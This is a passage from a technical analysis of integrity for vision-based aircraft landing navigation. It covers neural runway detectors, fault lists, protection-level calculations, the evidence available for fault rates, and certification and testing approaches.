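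Larger changes alone would not solve the problem, because blending images does not reproduce the effects of weather. Luo and colleagues suggest that blends can represent weather in addition to brightness and contrast. Suppose an engineer blends equal parts of a clear image and one taken in 3 km visibility, with the runway stretching from 2 to 5 km away. The blend keeps 57% of the original contrast at the near end and 50% at the far end. Real haze that leaves 57% at the near end leaves only 24% at the far end. A proof that covers every blend of the two images therefore does not necessarily cover intermediate levels of haze.

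Blending more images would reduce this mismatch. Engineers could also define the set by physical parameters. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does this for camera motion, using the geometric rule for how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, and applies the method to a runway classifier. A similar proof for haze would depend on how accurately the software renders it.

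Other researchers have verified networks closer to the landing task:

- Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, analysed networks that estimate an aircraft's pose during landing.
- *VerifIoU* (2024) examines whether a runway's bounding box stays in place and fits tightly when the image changes.
- *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) tests an Airbus prototype against three common image changes. It leaves simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast to future work, and names the limited size of network that current methods can handle as a major obstacle.

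An integrity claim depends on the combined errors of all the corners. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, replace the separate limit for each keypoint with a joint limit on all of them, and report that their method still works under strict limits where the method with separate limits fails. This suits a runway, because the height error is roughly a weighted sum of the corner errors, some of which cancel out. Their example is again a parked aircraft.

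Even a perfect robustness proof applies only to the images it starts from and the changes it allows. It does not give the probability that the weather on the next approach will produce images within that set.

### How often weather or a dirty lens stops the camera

Thys and colleagues set a continuity budget for a design in which the camera backs up the satellite signal. They allow outside causes to make both unavailable on 8 in 100,000 approaches. Because they allow the satellite signal to fail on 1 approach in 1,000, the camera can be unavailable on 8 in 100. They allot 5 of those 8 to weather, which they assume makes the camera unavailable on 1 approach in 20, and the other 3 to false alarms.

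With one check per second over a 150-second approach, the false-alarm share allows about one false alarm in 5,000 checks. The threshold of the four-corner residual test could then fall from 23 to 17. The test would catch more faults but would still accept the haze example above, which has a residual of 11.

A separate allowance permits the on-board vision equipment to fail to deliver a measurement on 1 approach in 10, even when the runway is visible. Thys and colleagues chose such a loose figure because dirt and water drops on lenses are common. They suggest using three cameras to improve it. If each camera failed independently on 1 approach in 10, all three would fail together on 1 in 1,000. Electronic failures could plausibly be independent, but rain can wet all three lenses at once.

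The weather figure is an assumed average. On a day when fog makes the camera useless, only the satellite signal remains, and the risk of losing guidance is 1 in 1,000, or 12.5 times the budget. Crews also need instrument guidance most on such days, since in clear weather they can often continue by sight. Thys and colleagues list night flights with a visible-light camera among the conditions that can prevent a measurement. Far more than 1 approach in 20 takes place at night, so the weather figure makes sense only for a camera that works in the dark.

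An infrared camera detects heat, so it does not need daylight. Chigot and colleagues cite earlier work that combines infrared and visible images to find runways at night. But paint and asphalt can be at nearly the same temperature, and the contrast between runway and grass can vanish for a while around sunrise and sunset. LED runway lights give off little heat in the direction they shine, so an infrared camera may not detect them. Thick fog blocks infrared light too.

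Combining two cameras also requires precise alignment. With the lens and pixels in these examples, a 0.05° misalignment shifts every corner by about 6 pixels. Thys and colleagues class errors in combining optical sensors as equipment failures, which the navigation system's own monitor does not check.

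## What an incomplete list of faults does to an integrity claim

A misaligned camera, a snow-covered runway edge or a parallel runway affects the protection level only if the designer lists it as a fault and gives it a probability. The integrity calculation adds up the risk from the listed faults. If a fault is missing from the list, the total is too low, and the result looks the same as a correct one.

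### The integrity condition

Bruvik and colleagues take their condition from satellite navigation. It is a sum over fault hypotheses, each of which assumes that one particular set of corners is faulty and the rest are sound:

$$\sum_{S} P(H_S)\, P(\text{error} > \ell \ \text{and} \ \|r\| < \tau \mid H_S) \ \le \ I_{REQ} - P_{NM}$$

S is the set of faulty corners. Four corners give 16 hypotheses, including the fault-free one. The first factor, P(H_S), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the image. The second is the probability, given that hypothesis, that the position error exceeds ℓ while the residual r stays below the test's threshold τ, so the system gives no warning.

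On the right, I_REQ is the integrity risk that the operation allows. P_NM is the unmonitored risk, the total probability of the fault combinations that the monitor does not check. The condition treats all of these combinations as dangerous, so it subtracts their total probability from I_REQ.

The protection level is the smallest ℓ that satisfies the condition. Suppose a fault has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and, when present, causes an undetected error beyond ℓ one time in 1,000. It contributes 10⁻⁷ to the sum, half the Category I budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

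Now suppose that a fault f can take any value. It can then equal Hδ, the shift of the corners that a change of pose δ would cause. Since HH†H = H, the residual becomes

$$r = (I - HH^{\dagger})(v + H\delta) = (I - HH^{\dagger})\,v$$

and δ has cancelled out. The estimated pose moves by the full δ, but the residual contains only ordinary noise. Whatever ℓ the designer tries, a large enough δ exceeds it. The protection level is therefore infinite, unless such faults are so rare that their whole probability fits within the budget.

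A residual test can cover a fault only if the sound corners are enough to determine the pose. With n keypoints and m unknowns, the number of faulty keypoints can be at most

$$|S| \le n - \frac{m}{2}$$

With four corners and six unknowns, the limit is one faulty corner. If another sensor supplies the exact orientation, only three unknowns remain and the limit rises to two.

### From a fault list to a protection level

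Bruvik and colleagues calculate the protection level in six steps. The figures below are for the distance to the runway, with the aircraft 2 km away on a 3° descent and four corners in view. They set the integrity budget and the false-alarm rate at 10⁻⁵ each, and the probability of a fault in any one corner at 10⁻⁴.

1. List the hypotheses. There are four, one for each corner, plus the hypothesis that no corner is faulty.
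2. Assign the probabilities. The researchers assume that corners fail independently, each with probability p, so the probability of exactly the set S is $p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}$. The four single-corner faults add up to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Combinations of two or more corners add up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is the unmonitored risk. Half of the remaining budget goes to nominal error and half to faults.
3. Set the threshold. The false-alarm rate gives a threshold of about 23 for the squared residual, so τ is 4.8.
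4. Find the worst fault direction. For each corner, the algorithm looks for the error that changes the position most for the least residual. For the simulated camera, this is a sideways shift of a near corner, with a slope g of about 95 m of distance error per unit of residual.
5. Find the largest fault that the test could miss. The fault half of the budget, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, divided by 4 × 10⁻⁴, allows the test to miss one fault in 80. It misses that many when the fault alone leaves a residual λ of 7.0.
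6. Add the nominal error. Its standard deviation σ is about 15 m, and its share of the budget gives a multiplier k of 4.6.

$$PL = g\lambda + k\sigma \approx 95 \times 7.0 + 4.6 \times 15 \approx 730 \ \text{m}$$

This matches the published result of over 700 m. About nine-tenths of that comes from a single assumed fault, a near corner displaced by 62 pixels, which is a third of the runway's width in the image. The algorithm linearizes the geometry around the estimated pose, which is a rough approximation for an error that large.

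The Category I budget is 50 times smaller than the one in the simulation, but the protection level grows by only about a fifth:

| | Budget of 10⁻⁵ | Budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored risk | 6 × 10⁻⁸ (0.6% of the budget) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ (30% of the budget) |
| Faults the test may miss | 1 in 80 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Largest fault it could miss that often, λ | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Multiplier for nominal error, k | 4.6 | 5.4 |
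| Protection level along the track | About 730 m | About 870 m |

The growth is small because the probability of a large error falls very steeply in a normal distribution. But the unmonitored risk does not shrink with the budget. Bruvik and colleagues leave it out of their derivation as negligible, which it is for a budget of 10⁻⁵. For a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷, it takes up 30%. If the fault probability of each corner rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,500, the unmonitored risk would take up all of that budget, and no finite protection level would satisfy the condition.

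Using more keypoints reduces the along-track protection level, and so does getting an exact orientation from another sensor. At 1 km, increasing the number of keypoints from four to 20 reduces it from over 400 m to about 32 m. These figures are for a camera 150 m above the runway, more than twice the height of the usual descent path at that distance.

Twenty keypoints form 190 pairs. If faults are independent, the chance that both keypoints in some pair are faulty is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, more than nine times the Category I budget. A system with 20 keypoints therefore has to monitor pairs as well. The remaining risk, from three or more faulty keypoints, is only about 10⁻⁹. Bruvik and colleagues also calculate that including pairs raises the protection levels, but by less as the number of keypoints grows.

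All of these results depend on an assumed fault probability that no fault statistics support. The researchers write that using the protection levels in operation first requires an upper bound on the actual detector's fault rate and a check of its stated uncertainties.

### Faults with a common cause

The assumption that corners fail independently matters more than the value of 1 in 10,000:

| Faulty corners | Total probability if faults are independent | Share of the Category I budget |
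|---|---|---|
| One | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Monitored |
| Two | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 30% |
| Three | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.002% |
| Four | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00000005% |

If 28 million aircraft land in the United States each year, a fault in all four corners with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ per landing would occur about once every 350 million years. Locking onto the wrong runway is such a fault, and pilots make the equivalent mistake on roughly one landing in 108,000.

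Suppose a detector locks onto the wrong runway on one approach in a million. The residual test accepts nearly all of these images, and the error is hundreds of metres. This fault alone contributes 10⁻⁶ to the sum, five times the whole budget. The formula for independent faults gives a figure ten billion times smaller.

The list of 16 hypotheses is complete in the sense that it includes the case in which all four corners are faulty, but the probability assigned to that case is wrong. Counting each corner's faults separately would not reveal the error. Suppose each corner is faulty on one approach in 10,000, and 1% of those faults come from a cause that moves all four corners. Each corner's record would look the same as it would with independent faults. Common causes would have to account for less than 0.2% of each corner's faults to stay within the budget, and a share of 0.2% would leave nothing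 for other risks.

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* points out that wrong pairings and solver failures do not fit the list. When the solver converges to a wrong pose even though every corner is correct, the calculation counts the image as fault-free and assumes that the position error follows the normal distribution.

Satellite navigation treats faults with a common cause separately from faults in single satellites. The satellite counterpart of the residual test has a newer form, Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (ARAIM), which uses several satellite systems together. In *Determination of fault probabilities for ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2016) distinguish a satellite fault, whose cause can affect only one satellite, from a constellation fault, whose cause can affect several at once. Each kind has its own probability, so analysts don't have to calculate the probability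 of a constellation fault by multiplying satellite fault probabilities.

A recent proposal for magnetic navigation assigns probabilities to map faults. Aircraft can estimate their position by comparing the magnetic field they measure with a map of variations in the Earth's crust, and an error in the map acts much like a wrong runway coordinate. *AMISS* (Shankar, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each surveyed point on the map has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being wrong. It monitors up to two wrong points in each stretch of flight and calculates an upper limit on the probability of more. It treats a wholly faulty section of map as a separate hypothesis, also with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

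A monitor cannot find a faulty section by comparing measurements within it, so Shankar and colleagues compare position estimates that use different parts of the recent flight, with an inertial unit linking them. They acknowledge that errors at neighbouring points probably occur together, which their model does not yet include. They also acknowledge that real fault rates need more study.

A vision system could likewise have a hypothesis in which the whole image is wrong. Its contribution to the sum would be

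$$q \times P_{miss}$$

where q is the probability of the fault and P_miss the probability that a check against other sensors fails to catch it. With q at one in a million, a check that misses one fault in 10 would reduce the contribution to 10⁻⁷, half the budget. Such a weak check is enough only because the fault is already rare. If q were 1 in 10,000, the check could miss only one fault in 1,000. Either way, nobody would think to require the check without the hypothesis.

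### How an assumed rate becomes a requirement

Thys and colleagues use a fault rate for the whole approach instead of one for each corner. They have two hypotheses: either there is no vision fault, or one or more landmarks are wrong. Because they assume that a vision fault lasts for the entire approach, the monitor's permitted probability of missing a fault is the fault share of the integrity budget divided by the fault rate:

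$$P_{MD} \le \frac{1.6 \times 10^{-7}}{1.6 \times 10^{-4}} = 10^{-3}$$

The fault share used here is the value that makes the two shares add up to the total. With the printed figure of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, the monitor could miss only one fault in 10,000.

The fault rate comes from an earlier publication that suggested 10⁻⁴, which Thys and colleagues raise slightly to be cautious. Bruvik and colleagues apply 10⁻⁴ to one runway corner, and Shankar and colleagues apply it to one point on a map. None of the three groups measured the rate, and they apply it to quite different things, so the repeated figure doesn't show that they agree on it.

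If the true rate is ten times higher, 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach, a monitor that misses one fault in 1,000 leaves a risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ from faults. Adding the risk from nominal error brings the total to about eight times the budget.

Designing for the higher rate has little effect on the protection level if the residual test can detect the fault. The test is then allowed to miss only one fault in 10,000, so with the same threshold, λ rises from 7.8 to 8.4 and the fault term of the protection level grows by about 8%. Precise rates matter more for faults that leave no residual, because the test misses nearly all of them and a tenfold error in the rate means a tenfold error in the risk.

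Doubt about a rate also adds to the risk. Suppose a designer is 99% sure that a detector never locks onto the wrong runway, but allows a 1% chance that it does so on one approach in 10,000. The average over both possibilities is

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

or five times the budget. To bring this average down to the full budget, the designer would have to be 99.8% sure, which is hard to justify for a fault that nobody has measured.

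Satellite navigation has several sources of evidence for its fault rates. According to *Bounding Fault Probabilities for Advanced RAIM* (2020), the GPS performance standards include a commitment on how often satellites fail. ARAIM users also receive a message containing validated probabilities of satellite and constellation faults. ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* says that the original satellite monitors assumed fixed fault rates, and that a ground system can now update the rates for the whole fleet without changing the equipment on board.

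Even with this support, collecting the evidence takes years. Alonso Alonso's *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM* extends an earlier study of Europe's Galileo satellites from 43 months of data to more than five years, and describes the longer period as only starting to become statistically significant. A ground network can also record satellite faults because each one affects many receivers at once, whereas a detector fault may occur in one camera on one approach and will go unnoticed unless another sensor reveals it.

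People also have to agree on what a fault is before they can count faults. Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) write in *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* that a precise definition is essential so that all observers can agree whether a fault has occurred. If some engineers call an 8-pixel error in haze nominal and others call it a fault, their definition is not precise enough.

### Rates per image and rates per approach

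An aircraft that takes 30 images per second collects 4,500 during a 150-second approach. A fault rate per image therefore differs from a fault rate per approach, and the ratio between them depends on how long faults last.

Suppose that glare misplaces a corner on one approach in 1,000 and that each episode lasts 15 seconds, a tenth of the approach. One image in 10,000 is then faulty, so the fault rate per approach is ten times the rate per image. If the same share of images were faulty at random, about 36% of approaches would contain at least one faulty image. If every fault lasted for the entire approach, only one approach in 10,000 would be affected.

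| How faults occur, with 1 image in 10,000 faulty | Approaches with a fault |
|---|---|
| Lasting the whole approach | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lasting 15 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random in single images | About 1 in 3 |

Random single-image faults are the most frequent but often the least harmful, since the next image can correct them. A Category I system must give a warning within 6 seconds, and a fault that lasts 15 seconds continues past that limit.

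The unmonitored risk also depends on whether the corner fault rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to a whole approach or to each check. The figure of 6 × 10⁻⁸ for two faulty corners is comparable with the Category I budget only if the rate applies to a whole approach. If it applies to each of 150 checks, one per second, and the checks are independent, two-corner faults add up to 9 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, which is 45 times the budget.

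García Crespillo and colleagues chose a landing method that calculates the position from each image separately, so that errors do not carry over from one calculation to the next. This makes the errors easier to describe, but a snow-covered runway edge can still cause the same error in the next image.

Because persistent faults recur in successive images, testing has to count approaches. If the true fault rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no fault in 30,000 independent approaches is

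$$(1 - 10^{-4})^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

A series of about 30,000 test approaches without a fault supports a fault rate below 1 in 10,000 per approach with 95% confidence, but no lower rate. If one fault occurred, the same conclusion would require about 47,000 approaches. A set of 30,000 images is not equivalent to 30,000 approaches, because the images may come from only seven approaches.

| Fault rate per approach | Fault-free approaches needed for 95% confidence |
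|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (assumed by Thys and colleagues) | 19,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 million |

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly four approaches a day would take 75 days to complete 30,000 approaches and about 100 years to complete 15 million. The 30,000 approaches might not be independent. If they were all to the same 30 runways, they would provide little evidence about how often the detector confuses surfaces at other airports. Retraining the network could change that rate and make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant.

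Flight tests help little because, as *PASS* points out, researchers cannot freely introduce rare vision failures during flight or reproduce them systematically. A simulator can produce thousands of cases in which the vision system locks onto the wrong runway, and the fraction a monitor fails to catch gives P_miss. Simulation cannot show how often the fault occurs in real operation (q), because researchers choose how often it appears in the simulator.

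### Ways to depend less on fault rates

GBAS avoids the problem of unknown storm rates by assuming that the worst ionospheric front is always present. A vision system could likewise assume that a single faulty corner is always present, with a moderate increase in its protection level. With a fault probability of 1 and half of the Category I budget, the test must miss no more than one fault in 10 million. λ rises from 8.3 to 9.9, and the along-track protection level at 2 km rises from about 870 m to about 1,020 m.

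Assuming that a fault is always present removes the need for a fault rate but makes the list of faults more important. GBAS can tolerate an ever-present ionospheric front because of its limits on the gradient and its geometry screening. A vision system designed on the assumption that all four runway corners could always be wrong by any amount would never be available. Each fault on the list therefore needs either a limit on its size or a check that catches it almost every time. For a wrong-runway lock, the map gives the size of the error, and an independent position can provide the check.

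Separating the vision and satellite solutions solves a different problem. If one filter combined all the sensors, satellite faults and vision faults would count against the same integrity budget. Each vision fault added to the list would leave less of that budget for satellite faults, so adding a camera to improve continuity would tighten the integrity requirement on a satellite service that already works. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues avoid this in *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System* by keeping camera data out of the satellite solution.

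A camera fault cannot corrupt the satellite solution, which keeps its established list of faults. The vision solution still needs its own complete list. Both solutions use the same inertial unit and altimeter, so a fault in either instrument can affect them both.

Thys and colleagues take no credit for how rarely the camera guides the aircraft. Their continuity budget allows the satellite signal to fail on one approach in 1,000, so a wrong-runway rate of one in a million when the camera is guiding would contribute an average of only 10⁻⁹ per approach. But jamming near an airport can force many aircraft to switch to their cameras on the same day, and each of them would face the full one-in-a-million risk.

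Additional checks reduce the risk only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a comparison with the altimeter and a comparison with the inertial position each miss one fault in 30. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one fault in 900. If both miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing. For example, a sideways shift onto a parallel runway leaves the height correct, so the altimeter comparison cannot catch it. The designer again needs a list of faults to determine which ones each check can catch.

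A check can also do harm. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* gives the example of a data set in which 60% of the measurements have the same large error. A method that rejects the minority would discard the correct measurements and keep the wrong ones. This could happen on a runway with new edge lines if the detector followed the old paint at six of ten keypoints.

Thys and colleagues suggest filtering the images and testing measurements for plausibility, so that fewer faults reach the navigation monitor. These tests would lower the fault rate in the denominator of their formula. A designer who uses a test to justify a lower fault rate cannot also count it as part of the monitor, because the remaining faults are the ones the test missed.

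The last option is to claim less for the camera. *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System* (Hecker, Angermann and colleagues, 2019) uses vision to monitor another navigation system during the approach. If that system meets the integrity requirement on its own, a camera fault can cause a needless alarm but cannot steer the aircraft, so the fault list matters mainly for continuity.

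If the designer takes credit for the camera's warnings, the camera must again meet an integrity requirement. Suppose the main system gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 100,000, and the camera must reduce that risk to 10⁻⁷. The camera can then miss at most one in 100 of these errors. This target is far easier to meet than 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the camera alone. A few hundred independent trials without a miss would support a claim to meet it, but the trials must include causes that affect both systems, such as spoofing.

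## How a threat model for vision could be built and approved

GBAS engineers built their fault list by recording storms, removing false gradients and describing the rest with a few numbers. They then set limits, simulated the worst case and kept watching for anything larger. Most of these steps have an equivalent for a camera, though few of the equivalents are complete:

| Step | GBAS | Equivalent for vision | State in late 2026 |
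|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Receiver networks record the ionosphere continuously | Record real approaches with an independent position | Mostly small private sets; the largest public set is synthetic |
| Screen | Compare neighbouring receivers, check extremes by hand | Separate detector faults from errors in labels, maps and reference positions | Possible case by case, without an agreed definition of a fault |
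| Parameterise | Slope, width, speed and total delay | Numbers for the scene, plus the network's response to them | Good for geometry, partial for weather, poor for markings |
| Bound | Limits just above the largest confirmed gradients | A largest error for each fault | Available for wrong runways, from the map |
| Simulate | Place the worst front on every pair of satellites | Search for the scene with the largest undetected error | Done for a few parameters at a time |
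| Maintain | Review at least once a year | Log faults in service, repeat the tests after retraining | Outlined by regulators |

### What carries over from GBAS

Collecting enough data is harder for vision because more things vary. The ionospheric wedge has four parameters, of which only three are independent. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and tested in a research project with the FAA. To check how well its images covered three position parameters, the team divided the range of each into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 combinations. It had images for about 700 of them. The missing combinations were dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent well off to one side.

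Adding visibility, the sun's height and direction, and the three angles of the camera's orientation would bring the number of combinations to a billion. The team's data also had no runways wider than 50 m, no desert surroundings and too few images in poor weather, and the team judged it incomplete.

Vision data would need screening, much as GBAS data does. On one of Daedalean's test flights, the guidance was slightly wrong because the runway database contained an error. An analyst comparing the camera-based position with a satellite-based one might notice the difference, but would have to trace it to the database before counting it. GBAS analysts similarly trace a false gradient to a receiver fault.

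Setting a limit with a margin works less well for vision than for GBAS. In GBAS, the range error grows in proportion to the gradient, so a limit 3% above the steepest observed gradient also leaves a 3% margin on the error. A network's error may not grow smoothly as haze thickens, so testing it in 5 km visibility and adding a small margin does not show how it will perform in 4.8 km.

### Why a retrained network needs new measurements

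Every receiver in the same place encounters the same ionospheric delay, so a storm that a few receivers recorded in Ohio in 2003 can set a limit for equipment built decades later. Most of the 8.5 m range error in the American worst case comes from the receiver's smoothing filter, but engineers know the filter's time constant and can calculate the error with one formula.

Daedalean combined several networks with the same design and training but different starting values. Their predictions for the same image varied more than Balduzzi and colleagues expected, which might be a sign of instability. Converting a finished network to run on the aircraft's computer can also change its output slightly, so Durand and colleagues, who developed the certification framework at Xwing, calculate the final performance figures on the converted version.

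A vision threat model could separate the scene from the network's response, so that the scene part stays valid when the network changes. The scene part would describe fog, sun angles, snow, displaced thresholds and neighbouring runways, with limits and, where possible, frequencies. The response part would state how far each of these moves the predicted runway corners for one version of one network, and engineers would measure it again after every retraining. For example, an airport's visibility records would belong to the scene part, and the corner error in 5 km visibility would belong to the response part.

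The separation is imperfect because the network also determines which details of the scene matter. One network may be unaffected by rubber deposits that another misidentifies as the edge of a marking.

### Finding faults by hazard analysis

Aircraft engineers normally begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what a system must do, then ask what happens if each function is lost or gives a wrong result, with and without a warning. The severity of the consequences determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly engineers must develop the equipment. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the loss or failure of landing guidance for two uses of their camera:

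| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |

The ratings for pilot advice assume daylight and good visibility, so the pilot can look outside and notice wrong guidance. On a Category I approach in cloud, the crew may not see the runway until the decision height, so wrong guidance could be much more dangerous.

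The study includes autonomous landing only as an example. Its hazard table for that use omits false runway detection, which it lists for pilot advice. A pilot can reject a false runway by checking a small picture of it on the display. Without a pilot, the same error could lead to wrong guidance and a catastrophe. Yet the study assigns runway detection the second-lowest of five assurance levels in both uses.

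A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its possible causes. Daedalean's tree for wrong guidance without a warning includes locking onto the wrong runway or another object, wrong runway dimensions in the database, and a wrong selection by the crew. It has no branch for identifying the right runway but misplacing its corners, and it gives no probabilities.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and traces the effects of its failure. This works for a camera mount, which can come loose and shift the whole image, but not for a neural network, which may contain millions of learned numbers and can misplace a corner when none of them is broken. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to identify an AI system's anomalous behaviour. It suggests extensive stress testing of the AI component,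 with further tests of the system and the aircraft.

A list that starts from functions can be complete in one sense, because the reported position is either missing, correct or wrong, and the system either gives a warning or does not. But "wrong without a warning" includes errors of any size, so no finite protection level can cover them all. Engineers have to know something about the causes before they can set limits and rates.

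### What Daedalean's tests can support

Daedalean's evidence came from 18 approaches in Florida in March 2021 and from statistics on recorded images. The system temporarily lost guidance on two approaches during the first flight, and the database error affected the second flight. Daedalean had not yet built the monitor that should have given a warning. Eighteen approaches can reveal common faults, but a fault that never appeared in them could still occur on up to 15% of approaches, at 95% confidence.

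Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how precisely a set of test images determines the network's average error. They divide each error by the standard deviation that the network predicts for it. If these scaled errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average over n images differs from the true average by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

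except with probability δ. The inverse error function erf⁻¹ is about 4.05 when δ is 10⁻⁸. With the team's cautious assumption that σ is at most 5, a test set of 10,000 images would give an ε of about 0.29.

The 10⁻⁸ is the probability of drawing a misleading set of test images, not an integrity risk. The network can make a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000 and still have an average error close to zero. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but errors on images from the same approach are not.

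### Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification is a search for simulated cases in which a system breaks a stated requirement. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, applied it to a camera-guided landing in the X-Plane flight simulator. A neural network located the runway roughly, and conventional image matching found the corners. A controller then flew a simulated Beechcraft Baron towards Ann Arbor airport in Michigan. The researchers set five requirements for the last 800 m before the runway:

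| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | From 2.6 m/s below to 5.1 m/s above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | Up to 1.5 m/s in either direction |
| Descent rate | From zero to twice the rate of a 3° descent |
| Sideways position | Within 2° of the centre line, measured from 3,048 m beyond the threshold |
| Height | Within 0.7° of a 3° path, with 305 m of tolerance in the touchdown point |

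To check whether these limits were realistic, the researchers compared them with data from an airline flight and a private flight. Both flights stayed within most of the limits but broke the one for forward speed.

The search first added artificial errors to one quantity at a time, with at most five trials for each size of error. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position, 15% in distance and 16% in height. The camera's errors were smaller than these limits, and the search found no violation when the aircraft started on the correct path.

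The researchers then started the aircraft up to 10 m off the path, sideways and in height. With perfect position data, the aircraft coped with offsets from −9 to +8 m in height and −6 to +7 m sideways. With the camera, these ranges shrank to −7 to +6 m in height and −4 to +6 m sideways. Vision usually failed when the aircraft oscillated so severely that the runway left the image.

Tests on individual images would not reveal this failure, because it depends on how the controller responds to the camera's errors. The boundary between safe and unsafe starting points was blurred, so a small margin may not be enough for a vision system. But the search included no wind, and its requirements were loose. At 800 m, they permit a sideways deviation of 134 m, more than three times the Category I alert limit.

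Durand and colleagues use a search to estimate the probability that a runway detector fails. In their example hazard table, the detector may miss the runway on no more than one approach in 10,000. Their algorithm, Bayesian safety validation, tests the detector at a few simulated points, fits a statistical model of where it fails, and uses the model to choose the next points. After 33 tests at different distances and descent angles, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. They had stopped the search early to illustrate what a developer could do next, such as improving the network or using it only within 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway.

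The estimate is the probability of failure at a randomly chosen point, but the target applies to a whole approach, which passes through every distance. The simulation covers distances of up to 4 nautical miles and draws most of its points close to the runway. A detector that always failed in the outermost 0.3 nautical miles would therefore have an estimated failure probability of only about 0.6%, even though it would fail during every approach from 4 nautical miles.

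Limiting the range also leaves the earlier part of the approach to another system. At 70 m/s, an aircraft takes only about 40 seconds to fly from 3.7 km to the Category I decision height.

Xwing reduced another risk by training on the runways it expected to use, including those at the 65 airports its cargo airline served. This should prevent most problems with unfamiliar runways, but not those caused by snow or new paint. The real images reserved for the final test came from nine flights, far too few to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

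Newer searches cover other conditions but are still narrow. Theau and Ducoffe's 2026 search varied only roll and contrast, and the two 2023 searches also varied only two parameters at a time in their main examples. None of the three varied the runway markings, so they provide no evidence about displaced thresholds or old paint.

### A safety argument that depends on the list

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, build a safety argument around lists of faults. GE Aerospace carried out the study for the FAA on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centre line after touchdown. They classify both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic. They name two causes at the network level: small image distortions and inputs unlike the training data. They state that their list of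 failures is not exhaustive.

The argument has three parts, called Overarching Properties. Intent means the requirements describe what users want. Correctness means the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means nothing else in the product has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network because engineers can't trace its parts to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require a countermeasure for every failure the safety assessment identifies and conclude that no part of the network can then cause unacceptable harm. This follows only if the assessment has found every failure, which they concede is hard to prove mathematically for a real-world system.

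One countermeasure is to require that the training data include all known variations that can affect the network's output, apart from deliberate attacks. Another is to install three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

Suppose each of the three networks is wrong on one landing in 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one landing in a billion, the rate Durand and colleagues list for catastrophic failures. If 1% of the errors have a cause that affects all three networks, such as misleading paint, the rate is one in 100,000. The three wrong results might also agree, in which case the flight management system would announce nothing.

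The example network provides little evidence of safety, and the study uses it mainly to test the argument. It was trained on about 179,000 images of a single simulated runway, and its error score was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions. One requirement covers both approach and landing, but all the images come from an aircraft moving along the runway. Paul and colleagues leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability.

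### Recording faults in service

Comparing camera and satellite positions can expose database errors, and it could also reveal other faults while the system is in service. A standard deviation of 8 m in the sideways satellite error just meets the Category I accuracy requirement. If the errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, they reach 40 m in about one comparison in 1.7 million. Almost every difference between the two positions larger than 40 m would therefore indicate a fault in the camera system, the runway database or the satellite signal.

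A useful record would contain the images, the version of the network, the corner positions and uncertainties it output, the camera's calibration, the other sensors' data and the weather report. The images are the most valuable part because they stay useful when the network changes. Airlines could pool them and run any network on them.

A fleet of 100 aircraft could fly 30,000 approaches in 75 days, which would provide 4.5 million images at one image per second. A laptop that handles 30 to 60 images per second could run a retrained network on all of them in one to two days.

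Airlines would have to keep images from a random sample of all approaches, because a retrained network can fail on images that the old one handled well. Training on these images would spoil them as a test. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team keep the test images and tell developers only the general characteristics of the failures. Replaying images still cannot reproduce a failure like the oscillation at Ann Arbor, where the camera's errors changed the flight path and therefore the images that followed.

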